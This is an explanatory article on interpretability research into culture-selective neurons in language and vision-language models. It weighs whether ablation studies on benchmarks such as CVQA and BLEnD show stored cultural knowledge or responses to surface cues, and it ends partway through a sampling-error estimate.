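# Do culture-selective neurons store cultural knowledge or respond to surface cues?

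## What culture-selective neurons are and how they are found

A culture-selective neuron is a unit inside an artificial neural network that is active more often, or affects the output more, when the input relates to one culture than when it relates to others. Several research groups reported such neurons in 2025, both in large language models, which process text, and in vision-language models (VLMs), which process images and text. The researchers usually start by ranking a model's neurons by how closely their activity follows a culture label in a dataset. They then switch off the top-ranked neurons and check whether the model does worse on material about that culture.

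The term describes a statistical pattern, not its cause. A neuron that is unusually active on questions about Japan may help the model recall facts about Japan. Or it may respond to Japanese lettering on a shop sign, which a network can detect without knowing any such facts. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, suggest that developers could edit culture neurons to make models fairer and more inclusive, but editing a neuron that detects lettering would be unlikely to achieve that.

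### Neurons in a decoder layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers, called the decoder, updates these vectors one layer at a time. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) write each new vector as the sum of the old vector, the output of an attention block, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, while the MLP block works on each token separately.

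Most of the research on culture looks for neurons in the MLP block, which in many current open models has a form known as SwiGLU. Call the vector that enters the block h. The block multiplies h by two matrices of learned weights, U and V, and so produces two longer vectors, hU and hV. It passes every number in hU through a function called SiLU, which multiplies a number x by σ(x), a value between 0 and 1 that grows with x. Large positive numbers come out almost unchanged, and large negative numbers come out close to zero. The block then multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry (written ⊙), and a third matrix, O, brings the product back to the original length. Leaving out small constant terms, the whole operation is:

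output = (SiLU(hU) ⊙ hV) O

A neuron is one coordinate of SiLU(hU), and its activation is the value of that coordinate for a given token. Each neuron has its own row in the matrix O. The block's output is the sum of these rows, each weighted by its neuron's activation times the matching entry of hV. The activation therefore acts as a gate, and a neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing to the output.

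*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) studies three VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each. The paper's figures imply that one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has about 530,000 MLP neurons across its 28 decoder layers. Yamamoto and colleagues use a broader definition of a neuron that also includes coordinates in the attention block's query, key and value projections.

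Images reach the same neurons after being converted into vectors. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) describes the common design, in which a vision encoder and a lightweight projector are attached to a pretrained language model that serves as the decoder. The vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and the projector converts those into vectors of the size the decoder expects. These enter the decoder in one sequence with the text tokens. Zhao and colleagues recorded activity only in the decoder and counted image and text tokens alike. One image commonly fills hundreds of positions in the sequence, while the question about it is a single short sentence, so image tokens probably make up most of the count.

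### Culture as a dataset label

To rank neurons by culture, researchers need inputs already sorted by culture. They take these from existing datasets, which are sorted in different ways.

The main source for images is CVQA, a collection of 10,374 multiple-choice questions about photographs. To build it, Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) asked people who spoke the local language and knew the local culture to choose the images, preferably from their own photographs, and to write questions that nobody could answer without looking at them. Each question is labelled with one of 39 country–language pairs, such as Indonesia–Javanese or France–Breton. Many questions are about the name of a dish or the city where a monument stands. Others require less cultural knowledge. One sample question in the paper, about the colour of the T-shirt on the youngest person in a group, requires none but has a culture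 label like the rest.

Zhao and colleagues used the English translations of all the questions so that the language of the text would not reveal the culture. They also merged the six Indian pairs into one group, and did the same with the four Indonesian pairs and the seven Spanish-speaking pairs, which left 25 groups. The "cultures" in their results therefore vary in breadth, since one group contains only the Breton-language questions from France and another includes both Uruguay and Spain.

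BLEnD (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a text benchmark about everyday life. It combines 500 question templates, such as one about the usual snack for preschool children, with the names of 16 countries and regions. Typically five people from each place answered every question. In the multiple-choice version, the most common local answer counts as correct, and the wrong options are answers that people gave in other countries. The question includes the country's name, and the model has to choose the snack that matches it. People from the same place often disagreed, and the most popular answer received an average of 3.16 votes out of five.

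Namazifard and Galke compiled MUREL from 69 datasets with 85.2 million tokens in total. It contains running text rather than a uniform set of questions, including proverbs, rules of etiquette, poetry, dialect samples and survey answers that the researchers rewrote as full sentences. The test measures how well a model predicts the text. Each text is labelled with one of six language communities: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian or Persian. Everyone who writes in English is therefore grouped into one culture.

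These choices are typical of the field. The survey *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) counted 37 papers out of 90 that used region as a stand-in for culture, 35 that used language and 17 that used both, and it notes that the two correlate strongly when the regions are countries. In a later survey, *CultureMINE* (2026), language was the main stand-in in 72.8% of papers and geography in 22.2%. Critics object most to the country label. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) argues from anthropology that nation-states are political constructions whose borders do not enclose uniform cultures. *CuBEs* (2026), which itself uses countries, concedes that class, gender, religion and ethnicity cut across national labels. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) takes the milder position that such stand-ins remain useful as a partial view of a culture.

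The labels also complicate the study of neurons, because a neuron's selectivity is always relative to the other labels in the set. Myung and colleagues found that answers from Spain and Mexico overlap heavily, as do answers from Indonesia and West Java. A neuron that responds to something Spain and Mexico share looks selective when the comparison includes only one of them, and much less so when it includes both.

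### Four ways to score a neuron

The scores that Zhao and colleagues compare all start from a neuron's activation probability. For a culture c, this is the share of c's tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero:

P(c) = (tokens of c with activation above 0) / (all tokens of c)

They computed activation probabilities only from questions the model answered correctly, to exclude noise from wrong answers. This makes some samples small. Pangea-7B, one of the three models, correctly answered about 22% of the 101 Japanese questions in the identification half of the data, so its activation probabilities for Japan are based on about 22 questions, compared with close to 500 for the pooled Spanish-speaking group. A few unusual photographs can therefore skew the Japanese figures much more than the Spanish-speaking ones.

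Four scores turn these probabilities into a ranking.

- LAP is the activation probability itself. For each culture it ranks highest the neurons that fire most often on that culture's tokens, whatever they do elsewhere.
- LAPE (language activation probability entropy) comes from research on neurons specific to one language. It divides each P(c) by the sum over all cultures, which gives shares p(c) that add up to 1, and computes the entropy −Σ p(c) ln p(c). Entropy is low when a neuron's firing is concentrated on few cultures and highest when it is even.
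- MAD (mean activation difference) is the distance between P(c) and the neuron's average over all cultures, regardless of sign.
- ConAct (contrastive activation margin) is the highest P(c) minus the second highest. It credits the neuron only to the culture in first place.

The scores can disagree sharply, as the table shows with four invented neurons and three cultures. Entropy is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

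| Neuron | P for cultures 1, 2, 3 | LAP, culture 1 | Entropy | MAD, culture 1 | MAD, culture 3 | ConAct margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.91, 0.90, 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.60, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Neuron A's shares are 0.50, 0.47 and 0.03, which gives an entropy of about 0.82. Neuron C's shares are 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29, which gives an entropy of about 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three cultures. LAPE ranks A as more selective because its entropy is lower. ConAct ranks C far ahead, with a margin of 0.20 against A's 0.02. Both rankings are reasonable, since A is nearly silent on culture 3 and C fires distinctly more on culture 1 than on the others. Whether a neuron counts as "selective" depends on which of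 these patterns the researcher is looking for.

MAD ignores the sign, so neuron A gets its highest MAD score for culture 3, on which it hardly ever fires. The neurons MAD selects for a culture can therefore include some that are unusually inactive on it. LAP ranks neuron B first for every culture, although B barely distinguishes between them.

Neuron D fires on one token in a hundred for culture 1 and never for the others. It is perfectly selective by entropy, but entropy depends only on proportions, so a neuron that fired on a single stray token would score just as well. To filter out such neurons, Zhao and colleagues keep only those whose highest activation probability exceeds the 95th percentile of all the values. They take the neurons with the lowest entropy as a pool, then choose from it those that fire most often for each culture. The filter would remove D, and its margin under ConAct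 would be only 0.01.

Scores built on activation probability favour neurons that fire on many tokens, which is a drawback if the aim is to find knowledge. A neuron that helps to recall one fact about one festival might fire only on the few tokens that name the festival, while a neuron that responds to the general look of a set of photographs could fire on thousands. Yamamoto and colleagues make a related point about text, that cultural content need not appear in every token, and they use a gradient-based score instead.

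Counting only activations above zero also discards information. An activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10, and a negative activation counts as inactive even though SiLU lets small negative values through. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much this matters for language-specific neurons by comparing the full distribution of activation values between languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the neurons that two methods based on activation probability assigned to English did no measurable damage to the model's English. The comparison of distributions found a set that did clear damage when removed, including neurons that operate in the negative range. The culture scores use the same threshold at zero, but nobody appears to have run this comparison for cultures.

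Zhao and colleagues designed ConAct because some neurons vary widely across cultures in general, so a large distance from the average doesn't necessarily indicate selectivity for one culture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the standard deviation across cultures was larger than the mean for 12% of neurons. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, this held for only 148 neurons. Most neurons vary little. The standard deviation in Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages about 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The researchers nevertheless select a fixed 1% of all neurons for each culture, about 5,300 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, even if fewer than that are strongly selective for the culture.

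### Switching neurons off

A neuron can be active without affecting the answer. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) raise this objection to research on language neurons and argue that selecting neurons by activity confuses a preference for a language with importance for handling it. Researchers usually address this problem with ablation, setting the chosen neurons' activations to zero for every token while the model runs and leaving everything else unchanged. In the SwiGLU formula, this removes those neurons' rows of O from the sum. If accuracy falls on one culture's questions, the neurons contributed to those answers, and if it holds up on other cultures' questions, that contribution was to some degree specific to the culture.

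Replacing a neuron's activation with zero is convenient, but zero is not a typical value for many neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* instead replaces the activation with its average over the other languages, which keeps the neuron within its normal range. In the paper's checks, the older methods did no worse under this replacement than under zeroing.

Removing thousands of neurons might hurt a model regardless of which ones are removed, so the studies also ablate neurons chosen at random. Zhao and colleagues drew one random set of 1% from all layers and used it for every culture. Namazifard and Galke matched the size of the random set to each group of neurons they tested. Yamamoto and colleagues averaged over ten random draws, which also shows how much the result varies by chance. This baseline controls for the number of neurons but not for how often they fire or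 which layers they are in, and a random set will usually differ from a selected one in both respects. Ablating a selected set can therefore do more damage partly because its neurons fire more often.

A high score shows that a neuron's activity correlates with a culture label, and a drop after ablation shows that the model was using the neuron. But many other properties of the inputs also correlate with the label. In CVQA, the share of photographs that the annotators took themselves and the mix of questions both vary by country-language pair. The India–Bengali set, for example, has unusually many questions that begin with "how". In BLEnD, the country's name accompanies the label by design, and in MUREL, the language does. A neuron could respond to any of these properties and still earn a high score, and the model could use that neuron to reach correct answers. The score and the ablation therefore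 don't establish which property the neuron responds to, or whether the model's knowledge of the culture is involved.

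## What would count as stored cultural knowledge

A culture-selective neuron could have at least three functions. It could detect a surface cue, a feature of the image or wording that tends to accompany a culture and that a network can recognize without storing any facts about that culture. It could carry a culture-identity signal, which marks the input as belonging to India, for example, but gives no other information about India. Or it could hold part of the model's stored cultural knowledge, meaning an association in the model's weights that supplies a fact the input does not contain.

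Recognition also differs from recall. Recognition is identifying what a picture shows or a sentence names, and recall is supplying a further fact about it from memory. Many questions about culture require both, and a wrong answer does not indicate which one failed.

### The tilgul question

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect of ablation with a question about a photograph of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery (unrefined sugar). The question, from the India–Marathi part of CVQA, asks on which occasion people typically eat the food. The options are Makar Sankrant, Akshay Tritiya, Rakshabandhan and Kojagiri Pournim. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly chooses Makar Sankrant, and still does after the researchers ablate a random set of neurons. When they ablate the neurons selected by LAPE or by ConAct, the model chooses a wrong festival, which differs between the two methods.

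Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a disturbance of cultural knowledge. From their results as a whole, they conclude that such knowledge is "at least in part encoded locally", in a small subset of neurons. They also found that ablated models generally kept to the multiple-choice format, so the ablation had not simply stopped the models from following instructions. But a model could go through several steps to reach the answer:

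1. It registers the shape, colour and texture of the food.
2. It recognises the food as tilgul and not some other sweet.
3. It places tilgul in Indian, or more narrowly Marathi, culture.
4. It recalls that people eat tilgul at Makar Sankrant.

If the ablated model answers Rakshabandhan, it may no longer detect the texture that sets tilgul apart from other sweets. It may detect the texture but fail to connect it with tilgul. Or it may recognise tilgul but have lost the link between tilgul and its festival. The answer is the same in all three cases, but only in the last did the ablation remove a stored fact about when people eat the sweet.

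All four options are Indian festivals, so they already reveal the culture, and a model that links tilgul directly to Makar Sankrant could skip the third step. But the model might use the culture to choose between sweets that look alike. Losing the culture-identity signal would then also stop it from recognizing tilgul. An intact signal would not be enough for a correct answer, because "India" fits all four options equally. In this respect, the tilgul question is more demanding than BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, whose wrong options come from other countries.

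A correct answer is also weak evidence that every step is intact, because a model that has lost all relevant information and guesses at random will still be right a quarter of the time.

### Borderline cases

The definitions are easy to apply to Japanese lettering or to the date of a festival. Other cases are harder.

A neuron's role depends on what makes it fire and on what it adds to the model's internal vectors when it fires. Its row in the output matrix O determines what it adds. For example, a neuron can detect the word "Diwali" as a surface cue, without any knowledge of the festival. If its row makes the word "lamps" more likely, the neuron supplies a fact that the input did not contain, so it belongs with stored knowledge. If the row makes Indian topics in general more likely, the neuron contributes to a culture-identity signal. Scores based on activation probability ignore what the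 neuron adds, so they cannot separate these possibilities.

A torii is the gate at the entrance to a Shinto shrine. A neuron that fires on any torii, whether in a photograph or a drawing, helps recognise the object rather than just detecting red paint. But a network can learn to detect two posts and two crossbars without learning what the gate is for or where such gates stand, so the firing is still a response to a surface cue, though a sophisticated one. If the neuron's output also promotes the word "torii", the neuron stores a name, which a photograph of the gate does not contain. The answer to many CVQA questions is such a name, so for those questions recognising the object is almost the same as recalling the required fact.

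Devanagari is the script used for Hindi, Marathi, Nepali and other languages. A neuron that fires on all Devanagari text detects a surface cue, and that cue matches the culture label badly. Zhao and colleagues' Indian group includes questions from the Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu sets, and those languages use other scripts. Nepal also uses Devanagari, but CVQA has no Nepali group, so the neuron could appear selective for India only because the dataset leaves out the most obvious counterexample.

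The hardest case is a neuron that only links a dish to a country. A photograph of tilgul doesn't show that the sweet is Indian, so this link supplies a fact and meets the definition of stored knowledge. The link is enough to answer where tilgul comes from, but not when people eat it. Its effect on the rest of the model could also look exactly like a culture-identity signal, but the range of inputs distinguishes the two. A neuron that promotes "India" only in response to tilgul holds one fact, while one that also does so for saris and Devanagari pools many such links and carries a culture-identity signal.

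A culture-identity signal differs in kind from knowledge about the culture, because a signal that is the same for every Indian input cannot, on its own, favour one Indian festival over another, however strong it is. Detecting a cue and recognising an object differ in degree, depending on how many views and styles the neuron can handle. Stored knowledge also varies in degree, since a link from tilgul to Makar Sankrant might work for one spelling of the name or for all of them. Some neurons will fall into more than one category because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

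### What each reading predicts

The three readings lead to different predictions when researchers change the tilgul question. The table covers cases where the intact model answers the changed question correctly and the surface cue is visual, such as the texture of the sweet in a photograph.

| Change to the question | Visual surface cue | Culture-identity signal | Stored link from tilgul to the festival |
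|---|---|---|---|
| A line drawing replaces the photograph | The neuron falls silent, and ablation does little harm | The neuron stays active | Ablation still causes an error |
| A paraphrase of the question, with the same photograph | No change | No change | No change |
| No picture, and the text names tilgul | The neuron is silent, and ablation does little harm | The neuron is active, but ablation does little harm if all the options are Indian | Ablation still causes an error |
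| The same photograph, but the question is about the sweetener in tilgul | Ablation can cause an error here too | Ablation does harm mainly if the options come from different cultures | Ablation does little harm |

Paraphrasing the text can help test whether a neuron responds to a textual cue, but not whether it responds to a visual one. A neuron tuned to a particular phrase should stop activating when that phrase is removed, while a neuron that stores cultural knowledge should still activate after any rewording that keeps the meaning.

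In the last row, losing the stored fact does the narrowest damage. A model that can no longer recognise the sweet will do badly on every question about the photograph, but one that has lost only the link to the festival should still answer correctly that tilgul contains jaggery.

A neuron might also store several facts about tilgul, in which case ablating it would cause broad damage too. The text-only question helps here because failing to recognise a picture cannot explain an error on it. Even then, the neuron may only help the model process the name "tilgul" rather than store anything about the sweet. The best evidence for a stored fact would be an error that persists across pictures, text and paraphrases but disappears when the question is about something else.

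### The case that MLP neurons store facts

The idea that MLP neurons could store facts came from outside research on culture. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that the MLP block (which they call a feed-forward layer) works like a memory with many entries. Each entry has a key, which determines what inputs activate it, and a value. The block adds each value to its output, weighted by how well the input matches the key. In the SwiGLU formula, the columns of U and V act as keys and the rows of O as values. Yamamoto and colleagues rely on this reading when they look for culture neurons.

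Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these beginnings and found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, they were more often about meaning, and one key in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

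The researchers then converted each value into a prediction of the next word. In the top layers, the value's highest-ranked prediction matched the word that followed the key's strongest trigger in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. The MLP block therefore links patterns in the input to likely outputs. But most of these patterns are far from facts about the world. For example, a key for television shows is closer to a topic detector than to a memory of any particular show. By analogy, a key for text about India would fit the culture-identity reading at least as well as the knowledge reading.

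Geva and colleagues also found that a single entry usually does not determine the layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 entries in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's combined prediction differed from every individual entry's top prediction. If cultural facts are stored in the same way, they are likely to be spread over many neurons, each adding a little to the answer.

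Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the stronger claim that a few identifiable neurons express a given fact. They used BERT, an early language model from Google that fills in missing words, and gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each neuron they computed an attribution score:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

In this formula, w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability the model assigns to the correct word. The method raises the activation from zero to w̄, with α as the fraction reached, and adds up the effect of each small increase on P. A neuron gets a high score if its activation makes the correct word much more likely, regardless of how strongly it fires.

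A neuron could still score highly because it helps with grammar or with one particular phrase. Dai and colleagues therefore phrased each fact in several ways, using about nine templates per type of fact on average, and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of the phrasings. This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts of different types, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no neurons.

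Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct word by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons selected by activation size alone reduced the probability by only 1.5%, and nearly half of those neurons were the same even for unrelated facts. These results are a reason for caution about LAP and, less directly, ConAct.

Dai and colleagues also collected sentences from the web to see what activates the neurons. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland responded strongly to sentences stating that fact, and weakly to a sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. Neurons that responded to Irish topics in general would have responded strongly to both. However, only the strongly activating sentences in the paper's example contain the word "capital", so the neurons may partly detect that a sentence is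 about capitals. This would also explain why facts of the same type shared more than one neuron on average.

Dai and colleagues isolated about four neurons for one fact, while Zhao and colleagues ablated thousands for one culture. A set that large could include neurons of all three kinds. Zhao and colleagues also had no equivalent of the paraphrase filter, so their method would not remove neurons that respond to the wording of particular questions.

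### Objections to knowledge neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar instead of facts. They looked for neurons that help BERT choose between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those". They found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. This grammatical information was about as localised as facts were, and in the same upper layers. If the method finds "knowledge neurons" for a rule of agreement, its success with facts doesn't show that it has found a separate store of facts.

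The plural neuron's effects did not match the grammatical rule exactly, either. Suppressing it lowered the probability of "these" and "several", but also of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but appears more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. A neuron that links tilgul with Makar Sankrant could also reflect how often the two terms appear near each other in the training text.

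The effects were also too weak to control the model's answers. Suppressing the grammar neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. Dai and colleagues' experiment reduced the probability of the correct word by 29%, which can also leave the answer unchanged. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.57, for example, the correct word is still the most likely one.

Niu and colleagues then tested a method called ROME, which changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP block. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed a sentence about Canada's capital with "Rome", but still described Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues argue that a model that had really stored the new fact would apply it in both directions and to synonyms. They describe the contents of MLP blocks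 as "token expression patterns" and deny that these amount to knowledge.

This evidence is weaker against stored facts than against ROME. ROME adds an association by optimising for a particular prompt, so a narrow result doesn't show that what the model learned in training was equally narrow. Niu and colleagues also set a higher standard for knowledge than the definition used here. An association that produces "Makar Sankrant" for one spelling of tilgul but not for another would meet the definition and fail their test. It makes sense to treat such an association as a poor form of knowledge, and to test for it with paraphrases and synonyms, since it would be of little use to a developer who wants a model to understand a culture.

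Another objection is about what interventions can prove. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, which adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as the Space Needle, until the model can no longer name the city it stands in. The method then restores the original vectors in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability of "Seattle" returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carried information about the fact.

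Hase and colleagues expected edits to work best where tracing located the fact, but found almost no relationship. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME's edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was little more useful for erasing a fact than for replacing it. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model holds in others. An intervention can therefore change an answer without acting on the place where the model stored the fact.

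Hase and colleagues worked with whole layers and short English sentences, so their numbers don't transfer directly to individual culture neurons. Ablation also differs from editing because it only removes what a neuron already contributes and cannot add a new answer. But a model depends on the neurons that pass information along as much as on those that store it, so a drop in accuracy after ablation doesn't show where the fact is stored.

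### Newer tests

More recent studies have developed the knowledge-neuron idea without settling these objections. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares MLP neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. These features are directions in activation space that researchers find by training a second network to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. If neurons are nearly as interpretable as SAE features, the case for studying them directly is stronger. But a neuron can be very easy to interpret without storing cultural knowledge, for example if it fires on all Devanagari script.

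*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process images. Its method suppressed the target knowledge more effectively than an earlier method did. The neurons found by the earlier method had less effect on other knowledge, but they were also only weakly related to the target. The study also examines where in an image the selected neurons respond most strongly and which words they correspond to, which helps find neurons that connect an object with its name. A neuron that responds to the sweet in the photograph and promotes the word "tilgul" would meet both criteria, but it may play no part in recalling the festival.

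In the most direct test for culture, Yamamoto and colleagues asked whether the neurons they identified carry a general signal about cultural context or represent particular pieces of knowledge. They reasoned that a general signal should help with most questions. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, they computed each neuron's contribution to individual BLEnD questions about food, work and sport. They used only questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.5. The top neuron for Iran contributed positively to 38% of the Iranian questions, and the top neuron for culture in general contributed positively to 29% of all questions. They concluded that the neurons mainly encode knowledge.

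The result is evidence against a culture-identity signal that works the same way for every Iranian question. It is weaker evidence for stored facts, because a neuron that responds to a word or theme found in a third of the questions would produce a similar figure. A neuron that contributes to 38% of a country's questions also covers much more than the single facts that Dai and colleagues studied. The top neuron for culture in general is in an attention block, whereas the knowledge-neuron thesis places facts in MLP blocks.

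## What ablation shows in vision-language models

The main evidence for culture-selective neurons in vision-language models comes from a study by Zhao and colleagues, first released in October 2025 and presented at the EACL conference in March 2026. They found that switching off 1% of a model's MLP neurons can lower its accuracy on questions about one culture by about five percentage points while barely affecting its accuracy on questions about others. The effect is clear in two of the three models they tested. But switching off neurons that detect visual features common in a culture's photographs would have much the same effect.

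### How the experiment worked

The researchers split CVQA into a set of 5,178 questions for finding neurons and a set of 5,196 for testing them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, they used the correctly answered questions in the first set to select the top 1% of neurons for each of the 25 cultural groups, once with each scoring method. They then ablated those neurons while the model answered the second set, and compared its answers with those of the intact model.

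The models had to reply with the full text of an option instead of its letter, because language models tend to favour certain letters. Decoding was deterministic, so any change in an answer came from the ablation, not random sampling.

Testing on a separate half guards against neurons that were selected because of a few odd photographs in the first half, since removing them should do no special harm in the second. This protection is incomplete if some photographs have two questions, one in each half. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether their split kept such pairs together.

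The researchers tested each group's neurons on all 25 groups of questions. For every model and scoring method, this produced a grid with 25 accuracy changes for a culture's own neurons and 600 for other cultures' neurons. The self-cross gap is the average of the 25 minus the average of the 600. A large negative gap means the neurons matter most for the culture they came from.

The gap also rules out two simpler explanations, provided that their effects add together. Some groups' questions may be easy to disrupt whichever neurons are removed, and removing some groups' neurons may harm performance on every group's questions. But each set of questions and each set of neurons appears once among the 25 results and 24 times among the 600, so these general effects contribute equally to both averages and cancel out.

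Alongside accuracy, the researchers measured the flip rate, the percentage of answers that changed at all.

### Results by model and scoring method

The table shows the average results. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, and "own" means the neurons came from the culture being tested. The random set was the same for every culture, so it has only one value.

| Model | Selection method | Accuracy change, own | Accuracy change, other | Flip rate, own (%) | Flip rate, other (%) |
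|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | 12.61 | 4.25 |
| | MAD | −4.64 | −1.31 | 12.03 | 5.96 |
| | LAPE | +0.56 | +0.61 | 4.64 | 4.12 |
| | LAP | +0.96 | +1.07 | 17.05 | 17.21 |
| | Random | −0.19 | – | 4.66 | – |
| Pangea-7B | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 | 12.99 | 7.34 |
| | MAD | −4.20 | −1.34 | 13.55 | 8.80 |
| | LAPE | −0.74 | −0.37 | 6.52 | 6.18 |
| | LAP | +1.00 | +0.89 | 24.10 | 23.82 |
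| | Random | 1.02 (no sign given) | – | 6.45 | – |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 | 9.58 | 7.63 |
| | MAD | −1.46 | −0.53 | 7.74 | 6.56 |
| | LAPE | −4.43 | −4.44 | 11.44 | 11.28 |
| | LAP | −2.50 | −2.74 | 17.82 | 17.74 |
| | Random | −0.50 | – | 7.01 | – |

ConAct produced the largest gaps in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (−4.88) and Pangea-7B (−3.61). In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating another culture's ConAct neurons changed about as many answers as ablating a random 1% of neurons.

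ConAct might have selected neurons from layers that are unusually easy to disrupt. In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues report checking this with a random set that has the same number of neurons in each layer as the ConAct set. They say its effects were comparable to those of the ordinary random set but give no figures. The check does not control for how often the neurons fire.

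The drops are modest compared with the models' intact accuracy. The intact Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 57% of the test questions correctly, averaged over the 25 groups, ranging from 40% for Breton to 74% for Singapore. (This average is calculated from the rows of the paper's table, which don't match its printed average of 64%.) Guessing among four options would give 25%, so ablation with ConAct removed about a sixth of the model's advantage over guessing. The share was similar in Pangea-7B and about 6% in LLaVA. Even if the neurons store cultural knowledge, the models could answer most of these questions without them.

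LAP selects the neurons that fire most often. Removing them changed 17% of the answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 24% in Pangea-7B, but accuracy rose by about one point in both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these neurons may encode spurious or overly dominant features, so that ablation acts like pruning. Removing a culture's own neurons had nearly the same effect as removing other cultures' neurons, probably because LAP selects many of the same neurons for every culture.

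Ablating the neurons LAPE selected lowered LLaVA's accuracy the most, but the drop was almost the same whether the neurons came from the culture under test (4.43 points) or from another (4.44 points). LAPE had therefore found neurons that LLaVA needs for CVQA questions in general. If the researchers had tested each set only on its own culture, LAPE would have looked like the best way to find culture neurons in LLaVA.

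The selection procedure may explain this. According to the published paper, LAPE picks each culture's 1% from a pool of at most 5% of all neurons. Because all 25 cultures share this pool, each neuron in it must belong to at least five cultures' sets on average. Ablating one culture's neurons would then often remove neurons that also belong to another culture's set.

The first version of Zhao and colleagues' paper describes two of the methods differently. In that version, LAPE assigns each neuron to only one culture, and the MAD score depends on the size of the activations as well as their frequency. The results in the two versions are identical to the last digit, so at least one version's descriptions presumably don't match the code that produced the results. Both versions define ConAct the same way, so the discrepancy weakens the comparison between methods more than it weakens the main result.

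Le and Li found a similar weakness in LAPE when studying language neurons. In Llama 2 7B, masking the neurons that LAPE selected caused small and fairly uniform changes across languages. Masking the neurons selected by their own method, which chooses neurons by relevance to the output, lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 22%. Failing to find selective neurons with LAPE is therefore poor evidence that a model has none.

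### The weak effect in LLaVA

In LLaVA, the ConAct gap is only −0.76. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this model may encode cultural knowledge more diffusely, so that removing a small set of neurons does less harm. That is possible, but it assumes that ablation removes knowledge. If the neurons instead detect visual features, LLaVA may have more ways of detecting them.

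LLaVA's neurons are at least as sensitive to culture as those of the other models. The standard deviation of a neuron's activation probability across cultures averages 0.020 in LLaVA, compared with 0.015 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.017 in Pangea-7B. Evidently, a model's neurons can respond differently to different cultures even when removing them does little selective damage.

The two models with clear effects, Pangea-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, are closely related. Pangea-7B is built on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the direct predecessor of the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while LLaVA is built on Mistral 7B. The experiment therefore found a clear effect in one family of language models and at most a faint one in the other.

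### Sampling error

Zhao and colleagues do not give margins of error, but their flip rates allow a rough estimate, which is not in the paper. Each question adds −1, 0 or +1 to the change in the number of correct answers, and it can only add something other than 0 if the answer flipped. For n questions and a flip rate f, the standard error of the accuracy change is therefore at most about √(f/n). With 150 questions, a typical number for one culture, and the 12.6% flip rate of ConAct in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this is:

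√(0.126 / 150) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

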